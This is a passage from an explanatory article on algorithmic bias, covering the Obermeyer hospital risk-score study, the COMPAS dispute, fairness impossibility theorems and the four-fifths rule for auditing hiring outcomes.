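# Stakeholder Processes for Finding and Correcting Bias in Algorithmic Systems

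## How algorithms come to discriminate and who has a say in it

Algorithmic bias occurs when computer-assisted decisions turn out systematically worse for one social group than for another without good reason. Hospitals, courts, employers and lenders all use software that predicts how a person will fare or behave, and since the mid-2010s researchers and journalists have documented such bias in several of those fields. The remedies are mostly processes: outside researchers audit a system, companies review their own, designers consult the people affected or bring them into the design, and some laws require checks. How much these processes can achieve depends on where the bias comes from and who can see it.

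An algorithmic system is a computer model together with the people, rules and organisation that turn its output into decisions. A decision subject is a person the system helps make decisions about. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, operates or oversees the system, or is affected by it. A protected group is a group of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

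### From past cases to a decision

Developers usually build a model from records of past cases whose outcomes they already know. Each record contains inputs, such as age or earlier diagnoses, and a label that records the outcome, such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. During training, a computer searches for the formula whose outputs come closest to the labels across all the records. Developers can then apply the formula to a new person, whose outcome nobody knows yet, to get a score. Someone must still set a threshold and a rule for what happens to people who score above it.

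American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations applied such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model used a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs) but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and asked the patients' own doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

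### Where the bias enters

The care algorithm's bias began with the choice of what to predict. Nobody disputed its spending records, so it is a good counterexample to the popular slogan "bias in, bias out", which attributes bias to the data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists that slogan among the field's myths.

Databases don't record need for care directly, so the developer trained the model to predict total medical spending in the coming year. It did this well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues counted 4.8 active chronic conditions per Black patient and 3.8 per White patient, and at any given score Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney readings. Both findings hold because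 Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the sample had insurance. The researchers discuss possible reasons, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust and doctors' prejudice, without deciding between them. Whatever the reasons, predicting spending accurately meant overlooking sick people on whom the health system spent little.

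The figure most people quote for how much a better target would have changed comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the score was meant to forecast, which no hospital knows when it must choose patients. A second exercise is a more realistic guide. The researchers trained three new models, each with a different target, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

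| Target of the model | Share of all spending in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target alone nearly doubled the Black share but made the forecast of spending less accurate. The effect was large, though much smaller than the simulated one.

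Algorithms can also fail a group because the data on that group is scarce or poor. Brookings' *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* describes face-analysis software that did badly on darker-skinned women, largely because the training photographs included too few of them. Even when records exist, they may be worse for some groups. In the cohort used in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), family history of disease was a less complete guide to risk for Black participants, and a model that did not use race underestimated their risk.

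Labels can also be biased. A judge wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call a systematic gap between the outcome of interest and the recorded outcome label bias. They cite research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. The count of chronic conditions has a mild form of this bias, since a patient who sees specialists less often has fewer chances of a diagnosis. If that was true at the hospital, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the actual gap.

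Deleting race from the inputs did not help because other data can serve as proxies, which are permitted pieces of data that partly reveal a protected trait. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode reveals a good deal about race. Brookings recounts that Amazon once chose areas for same-day delivery by number of subscribers, distance from a warehouse and availability of drivers, and ended up leaving out poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the hope that removing the trait will be enough, and point out that most of the remaining data is shaped by the same history of discrimination.

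It can be hard to decide which inputs to remove. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, but a model trained on arrests will give them the higher score because heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an input should be dropped if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They then re-examined the care programme, using the synthetic copy of the patient data that the 2019 team had released. A model that still predicted cost, but did not use past costs or demographic details, identified more patients with three or more chronic diseases than the full model did. It also selected more Black patients at every programme size.

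The threshold determines who gets a place on a programme, and two rates describe the result. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the system picks. Its base rate is the share that truly has a given property. In the hospital's records, for instance, the base rate of hypertension was 44% among Black patients and 29% among White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the selection rates were about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for White patients. An inspector who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because the bias is visible only when selection is compared with how ill the patients were.

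How people use the score also matters. Doctors had each patient's file and the final word on many enrolments, so they could have corrected the ranking, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random within each score band. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (the study reports p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

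An algorithm's decisions also affect the data used to train it later. If a company shows Black customers mainly high-interest credit cards, it collects their clicks on those cards but no data on how they would respond to cheaper ones. Brookings warns that this feedback loop can deepen bias over time. Something similar could happen in health care. Care management raises spending on primary care and home help, so a model retrained on later bills might score enrolled patients as even needier, while bills for the patients it had not selected stayed low. However, the same programmes aim to cut emergency spending, so the net effect is uncertain, and the 2019 team did not trace it.

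### What happened to the care algorithm

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the results. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. In this test on stored data, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product, but they do not report that any hospital used such a version or that any patient gained a place as a result.

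In a letter on 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company said publicly that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

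### Unequal results and unjustified ones

That statement was true, and it shows that unequal numbers do not settle a dispute over bias. Brookings counts an outcome as biased only if it is systematically less favourable to a group and no relevant difference between the groups justifies it. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so lower average risk scores for women may be warranted. Researchers have turned such judgements into formal criteria, which conflict with one another, but someone must first decide which differences are relevant.

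Whether expected spending is relevant to the care programme depends on what the programme is for. If it exists to save money, spending looks relevant, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice reasonable for that reason. They also note that these programmes save money by preventing emergencies, not by lowering all costs. A hospital that cared only about its budget therefore still had reason to predict avoidable costs instead, which would have brought in more Black patients. To that extent, the defence of the original target seems weak even if the goal is to save money.

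Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means using the protected trait itself to treat people differently, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule has unequal results. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that, where the law recognises disparate-impact liability, an organisation can be held liable for the effect of a policy without evidence that it intended to discriminate. The care algorithm excluded race, so its harm was a disparate impact. In July 2026 the US health department, HHS, followed the Justice Department in dropping disparate-impact liability from its rules on race discrimination in federally funded programmes, though it will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

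Correcting one form of discrimination can mean committing the other. In the study of family history, adding race to the model raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4% and made the predictions more accurate for Black participants, but it meant using the trait itself. Changing what the model predicts avoids that conflict, although anyone checking the result still needs to know the patients' race.

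### Who can see the problem and who can change it

Knowledge of a system and power over it seldom sit in the same place.

| Stakeholder | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The target, the training data, the test results; often little about what happens to people afterwards | The target, the inputs, the formula |
| Buyer, such as a hospital's management | Its own aims and population; often little about how the developer built the model | Whether to buy, the threshold, the terms of the contract |
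| Operator, such as a doctor or caseworker | The individual case, including facts missing from the record | The decision in that case |
| Decision subject | Their own circumstances; rarely their score, and almost never anyone else's | Little directly; they can complain, appeal or go to the press |
| Auditor | Patterns across groups, as far as access allows | Nothing directly; they can report or publish |
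| Regulator | Complaints, and whatever it can compel organisations to disclose | The rules, the penalties, whether use continues |

A Black patient whom the care algorithm had passed over could not have discovered the bias alone, and neither could a doctor who saw one patient at a time, because finding it required comparing thousands of files. The 2019 team found it because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on the patients' later health. Researchers outside the company seldom get all of these, and most have to test a commercial system without seeing inside it and guess how it works.

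Buyers can do more to check for bias than they may realise. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing the less biased target in this same case using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Many hospitals have the records for such a test. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) draws on a federal survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, and that 80% of those hospitals had models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Among hospitals using models, 74% had checked at least some for bias and 57% had checked all or most, while 21% did not know. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, using 2023 data, found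 that hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to check at all.

Kusner and Loftus argue that developers should work with the people a system is likely to affect, since those people know the history and the ethical stakes best. The care algorithm supports this argument but also shows that such knowledge is not enough. Scholars had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, and many patients could have described this from experience. But no one both connected that knowledge to a line in the technical specification and had the authority to change it.

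Knowing that a check took place is also of little help. A hospital could have tested the care algorithm by comparing predicted with actual costs, found that they roughly matched for both Black and White patients, and recorded no bias. The test of any audit, review, consultation or legal requirement is therefore whether it finds bias that matters to the people concerned, and whether anyone then changes the system in a way that reduces that bias.

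## What mathematics proves about competing definitions of fairness

The care algorithm forecast spending equally accurately for Black and White patients, but Black and White patients with the same score were not equally ill, so it passed one test of fairness and failed another. Computer scientists have written dozens of ideas of fairness as formulas, and some have proved that certain formulas cannot all be satisfied at once. The proofs are short and sound, but they rule out less than many accounts of them suggest.

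### Four kinds of result

Suppose a system flags some people as likely to have a property, such as committing another crime within two years, and we later learn who had it. Each person falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the system flagged them and whether they had the property.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the property | True negative | False positive |
| Has the property | False negative | True positive |

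"Positive" means only that the system flagged the person. The flag may bring a nurse or a prison cell. An auditor fills in the table separately for each group. It gives the group's base rate (written p in formulas) and selection rate, along with three others:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the system flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom the system misses.
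- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right.

Each of the two error rates is the share of people with a given actual outcome whom the system misclassified, while the PPV is the share of flagged people who turned out to have the predicted outcome. Much of the argument over fairness is about which kind of measure matters more.

### What the criteria ask for

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, on the principle that groups should share benefits and burdens in proportion to their numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it well suited to hiring and university admissions, and the four-fifths rule in American employment practice is a looser version of it. In medicine it can seem plainly wrong. At the hospital with the care algorithm, hypertension was much more common among Black patients, so treating equal shares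 of both groups would leave more sick Black patients untreated. Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel in the totals.

Requiring equal false positive and false negative rates reflects a different idea, that people who behave alike should run the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped to develop this criterion, told ProPublica that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". But a group's error rates can improve without anyone being treated better. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine prosecutors who begin to charge large numbers of Black people with minor drug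 offences. Suppose a court detains 100 of 500 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 20%. If 500 new low-risk defendants arrive, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%, even though the court still detains the same 100 people and the new arrests have harmed 500 more.

Under predictive parity, a flag is right equally often in every group, so a judge has no reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's group. But a court can satisfy this criterion while applying a harsher standard to one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel construct a case in which the threshold for "high risk" is lower for one group, yet the flags are equally reliable in both. The court then detains some members of that group while releasing equally risky members of the other.

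Calibration extends the same requirement from the flag to every score. Among defendants who score 7 out of 10, for example, the same share of each group should reoffend. Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, because one group may have more members far above it. Calibration also doesn't prevent deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes where many borrowers default. The bank scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants.

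Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, one of two further definitions that do not compare group averages. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity that someone supplies for the task. Choosing that measure is the hard part. For instance, two people with identical arrest records may have behaved differently if only one of them lives in a heavily policed area.

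Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything caused by their membership had changed too. The aim is that race or sex should not cause the outcome. Applying the definition requires a model of what race or sex causes, and it is seldom possible to tell from the data alone which model is right. Counterfactual fairness can also forbid an adjustment that helps a group. In Broward County, Florida, women with a risk score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. A tool that rates a woman as less risky because she is a woman would generally fail the counterfactual test.

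### The dispute over COMPAS

The Broward County scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 based partly on a questionnaire. The county used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that it was not.

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a flag. The figures below follow from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

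| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants, and among those who were, it had failed to flag White defendants far more often. Northpointe relied on the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again, shown in the last row. This was about 60% in both groups, and the company argued that a test with this property could not be biased. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected ProPublica's finding. Chouldechova confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity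 at thresholds of 4 and above.

Northpointe objected to ProPublica's method of counting "medium" scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that with only "high" scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times that for White defendants. That reply holds up, but in another reply in the same document, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a flagged White defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It based this on a calculation that a flag raised the odds of reoffending by a factor of 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants, because Black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending.

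The data also had a flaw that neither side raised at the time. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the file left too many reoffenders in it, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. It barely affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. The correction therefore affects Northpointe's exact figures more than ProPublica's main finding.

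The gap in error rates matters if a flag brings punishment. Chouldechova shows that if every flagged defendant receives the same extra penalty, the difference in average extra penalty between Black and White defendants who do not reoffend equals that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a penalty of one year and ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks more on average than White defendants who would not reoffend. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and seriousness of the charge explain some of the gap, but after adjusting for them, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

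### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova's identity explains how the same tool could pass one test and fail the other. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have the property, and the system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of people who lack the property, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

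FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

N cancels out. The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so the identity applies equally to a neural network, a questionnaire and a judge's hunch. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or never correctly flags anyone.

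In a hypothetical example, a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate, meaning the share of people it should flag, is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct, and it misses 20% of the people it should flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
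| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

People in group A who lack the property are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. Suppose the people running the system want to equalize these rates while keeping 80% of flags right in both groups. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would allow only 25 wrong flags there, and therefore only 100 right ones, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the property. Randomly dropping three quarters of the 500 flags in group A would have the same result. Raising group B's rate to 20% is impossible because it would mean 160 wrong flags and therefore 640 right ones, and only 200 people in group B have the property.

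They could instead give up predictive parity and keep the miss rate at 20% in both groups. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would wrongly flag 120 more people without correctly flagging anyone new, and only half of group B's flags would be right. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would be much better, since 94% of its flags would be right, but that requires a more accurate model of group A, which may not exist. If they do neither, the false positive rates stay unequal, as they did with COMPAS.

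COMPAS presented the same choice with less extreme numbers. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the White false positive rate, with equally reliable flags, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Flags were then right 69% of the time for Black defendants and, as before, 59% of the time for White defendants. But if both error rates for Black defendants matched the White ones, the tool would miss about 48% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The obvious way to match the rates, a separate cut-off for each race, would also be disparate treatment because it uses race itself to decide.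 Broward County told ProPublica that it had not made any changes.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property being predicted. The second is that people who lack the property have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who have it do too. No method of scoring can meet all three conditions unless the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

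The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the property. For a group with base rate p, this means that

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

In a group with a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. In a group with a base rate of 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0. Everyone with the property then scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

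Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but the simplest score that then satisfies them gives everybody the same number, so it cannot distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues add that when base rates differ, calibration is also incompatible with statistical parity, which requires equal average scores across groups, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

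### How much room small gaps leave

These results concern exact equality, which few people demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. That result is general and leaves open what is possible when an auditor tolerates a gap of, say, five percentage points.

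Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how many combinations of error rates satisfy several fairness measures at once when small differences between groups are allowed. For false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, they found the exact share. If the base rates differ by 20 percentage points and each of the three measures may differ by 5, three quarters of all conceivable pairs of error rates qualify. These include the error rates of a coin toss, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. For predictive parity, which is harder to satisfy, they had a computer count the feasible combinations on a grid. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

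They then examined five real data sets on school tests, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. For 32 combinations of a prediction task with a trait such as sex or race, they checked whether any list of people to flag could keep false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags nearly equal across groups, without making the flags less reliable overall. Such a list existed, at some size, for all but three combinations. One exception was a German-language test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. Suitable lists could exist despite a similar gap when base rates were nearer to 50%. For travel time to work in New York, racial groups' base rates differed by up to 21 points, but suitable lists could include up to 55% of the sample.

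However, the computer chose these lists using outcomes that were already known, while a hospital or court has to choose before it knows them. The experiment shows that a nearly fair selection is mathematically possible, but Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how to find a model that would make it. They also prove that dividing people into finer groups, for example by race and sex together, leaves the largest gap in base rates the same or widens it, which tends to leave less room for compromise.

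COMPAS shows that near-equality on several fairness criteria can be possible without being desirable. If the figures for White defendants stay as ProPublica found them, the identity allows a tool that wrongly flags 28% of Black non-reoffenders, misses 53% of Black reoffenders and is right in 64% of its flags of Black defendants. All three figures are within about five points of those for White defendants. But Chouldechova's version with equal error rates was apparently better for Black defendants on all three measures. It wrongly flagged about 23% of non-reoffenders, missed about 48% of reoffenders and was right in 69% of its flags. Passing all three tests approximately would therefore have meant making worse predictions for Black defendants than the tool could make. Near-equality on several criteria is worth looking for, but an auditor who finds it should check that nobody achieved it by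 making the predictions worse.

### Whether equal error rates are worth having

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that the impossibility theorems describe a painful sacrifice, because they think some of the conflicting criteria measure fairness poorly. They start from the rule that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then apply one threshold to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race.

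A rule that detains everyone above the same risk threshold will usually produce unequal error rates, even with perfect estimates of risk. Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 10% or 50%, and the court detains those at 50%. In one group of 1,000, half the members are at 50%. Of the 700 people in this group who would not have reoffended, the court detains 250, a false positive rate of 36%. In another group of 1,000, only 100 people are at 50%, and the court wrongly detains 50 out of 860, or 6%. The court treats equally risky people identically in both groups, and the rates differ only because the groups contain different mixtures of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The false positive rate reflects people far from the threshold as well as those near it, whereas discrimination shows in how a court treats people near it.

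Requiring equal false positive rates has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward County data and supposed that the best threshold for detention was 25%. Equal false positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants (the 2018 text swaps the two numbers, but its argument makes the direction clear). The court would then detain White defendants with a risk of 20% and release Black defendants with a risk of 30%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that, because victims of violence mostly know their attackers, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

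They also show how a developer could equalise the rates by discarding information. For both Black and White defendants, their original risk scores ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not about 75% of the time. They then made the scores distinguish less between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, which lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants until it matched the rate for White defendants. After this change, the scores ranked pairs of Black defendants correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is a concern for anyone who uses error rates as the sole test of a system.

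The argument is a strong one against treating any difference in error rates as proof of bias, but a weaker defence of a particular tool, because it assumes that the estimates measure the right thing. COMPAS predicted arrests, which can introduce label bias. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, applying one threshold to the skewed estimates holds those groups to different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and also that a single threshold may be wrong where detention does more social damage in one community than in another.

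Srebro's complaint also remains partly valid. In the example above, harmless people in the first group are six times as likely to go to jail as harmless people in the second, through no fault of their own. A court that cannot tell apart two defendants at 50% risk has not wronged the harmless one relative to the other, but people disagree about whether the difference between the groups is an injustice or bad luck. More statistics on the same decisions will not resolve that disagreement.

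### Looking beyond the single decision

Fairness definitions can still conflict when they measure how much people benefit instead of how often a system errs. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that, for resource allocation, fairness criteria that scale each group's benefit in different ways are incompatible.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the conflict arises because analysts look at one decision procedure in isolation, which can also lead them to approve models that deepen oppression while appearing fair. Green proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", in which analysts draw on legal and philosophical theories of equality to assess whether an algorithm can promote justice in practice. For COMPAS, they would consider why arrest rates differ and whether a high score should lead to detention at all,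 as well as how to set the cut-off. A false positive would be far less harmful if a high score led to help with housing or addiction instead.

This is good advice for a government designing a policy, and it is consistent with the theorem, in which unequal base rates are one of the conditions that create the conflict. But a judge with forty defendants to deal with tomorrow cannot change the base rates by then, so any rule the judge follows will fail at least one of the incompatible criteria. A wider view can reduce the consequences of that failure and, over a longer period, narrow the difference in base rates that causes it.

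### What fairness costs in accuracy

The impossibility theorems show that fairness criteria conflict with one another. They do not show that a fairer system must be less accurate, though people often confuse the two claims. Greater accuracy eases the conflict, which disappears at perfect prediction. On their grid, Bell and colleagues found 7,554 feasible combinations when fewer than a quarter of flags were correct and 10,007 when at least three quarters were. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for single thresholds and within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from treating people according to their true risk.

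The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is real but narrow. If a developer has already found the most accurate model that the data allow, adding a fairness requirement cannot make it more accurate by the same measure, and may make it less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be zero or more, so its size has to be measured.

In the studies that Bell and colleagues review, making models fairer reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Rodolfa and colleagues (2021) worked on four public policy problems and found models with equal false negative rates across groups whose flags were as reliable as before. They suspected this was because public agencies can usually help only a few people at the top of a list, where there are many nearly equivalent ways to choose. Celis and colleagues (2019) came close to perfect fairness on their chosen criteria with a small loss of accuracy, and Wick and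 colleagues (2019) improved fairness and accuracy together. These researchers set out to build fairer models, so their results may not represent what an ordinary developer would achieve, but they refute the idea that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy.

How much is lost by equalizing error rates also depends on how one weighs the errors. Had COMPAS matched the White error rates for Black defendants, it would have made about 384 fewer false alarms in ProPublica's sample and missed about 375 more reoffenders. It would still have classified 64% of Black defendants correctly, so by that measure nothing would have been lost. But Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, and on those weights the change would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person is the worse mistake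 would consider it a large improvement.

Whether a fairer model is less accurate depends on what it is supposed to predict. The alternative to the care algorithm, which was trained on chronic illness, was fairer and predicted illness more accurately, though it predicted spending less accurately.

### What is left to choose

Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they do not recommend how to settle conflicts between definitions, but people can use the mathematics to see the consequences of each option. Once they know the base rates and have fixed two of the three quantities in Chouldechova's identity, they can calculate the third. They can then discuss, for example, whether to miss 300 more people in group A or wrongly flag 120 more in group B.

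Someone still has to decide which outcome the system should predict, which groups to compare, and how large a gap to accept. Bell and colleagues advise settling the acceptable gap in advance with the people concerned and experts in the field. The choice of criterion depends heavily on what happens to the people the system flags. False positive rates deserve most attention when a flag leads to punishment, because the people wrongly flagged have the strongest complaint. When a flag leads to help, the strongest complaint comes from people who were wrongly passed over. A school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing might reasonably care about false negatives and also want to offer places to equal shares of rich and poor pupils.

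None of these decisions requires a statistician's authority, although developers often make them by default. Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, propose that everyone with a legitimate stake, including representatives of vulnerable groups, should agree on what fairness means for each system before anyone builds it, and should be free to conclude that no one should build it. They left the question of whether such agreements are workable to later case studies. Under the theorems, if base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, the participants cannot promise every group both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

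## What measurements of working systems have found

Once people have agreed what fairness requires, someone has to check whether a working system meets that standard. The simplest check is an outcome audit. The auditor collects records of the system's decisions, sorts the people concerned into groups and compares how often each group got the better result. The auditor does not need to know the formula inside the system or who deserved to be chosen. This makes the method useful in hiring, where employers never learn how the people they turned away would have done the job. Without that knowledge, an auditor cannot calculate error rates like those in the COMPAS dispute and has to compare selection rates instead.

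### The four-fifths rule

American regulators set a standard for comparing selection rates in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, looks for "adverse impact", meaning a gap between groups that is both large and unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor finds the group with the highest selection rate, s*, and divides the rate of the group of interest, s, by it:

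impact ratio = s / s*

A ratio below 0.8 counts as large, hence the name "four-fifths rule". The auditor then tests for chance. If the two groups have n and n* applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined, the test statistic is

z = (s* − s) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/n*)]

If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap big enough to give a z of 1.96 would occur about one time in twenty.

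An employer who selects 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.6, but z is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, z rises to 9.1. In a very large sample, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Selection rates of 60% and 57% with 10,000 applicants in each group give a z of 4.3, but the impact ratio is 0.95, which the four-fifths rule does not flag.

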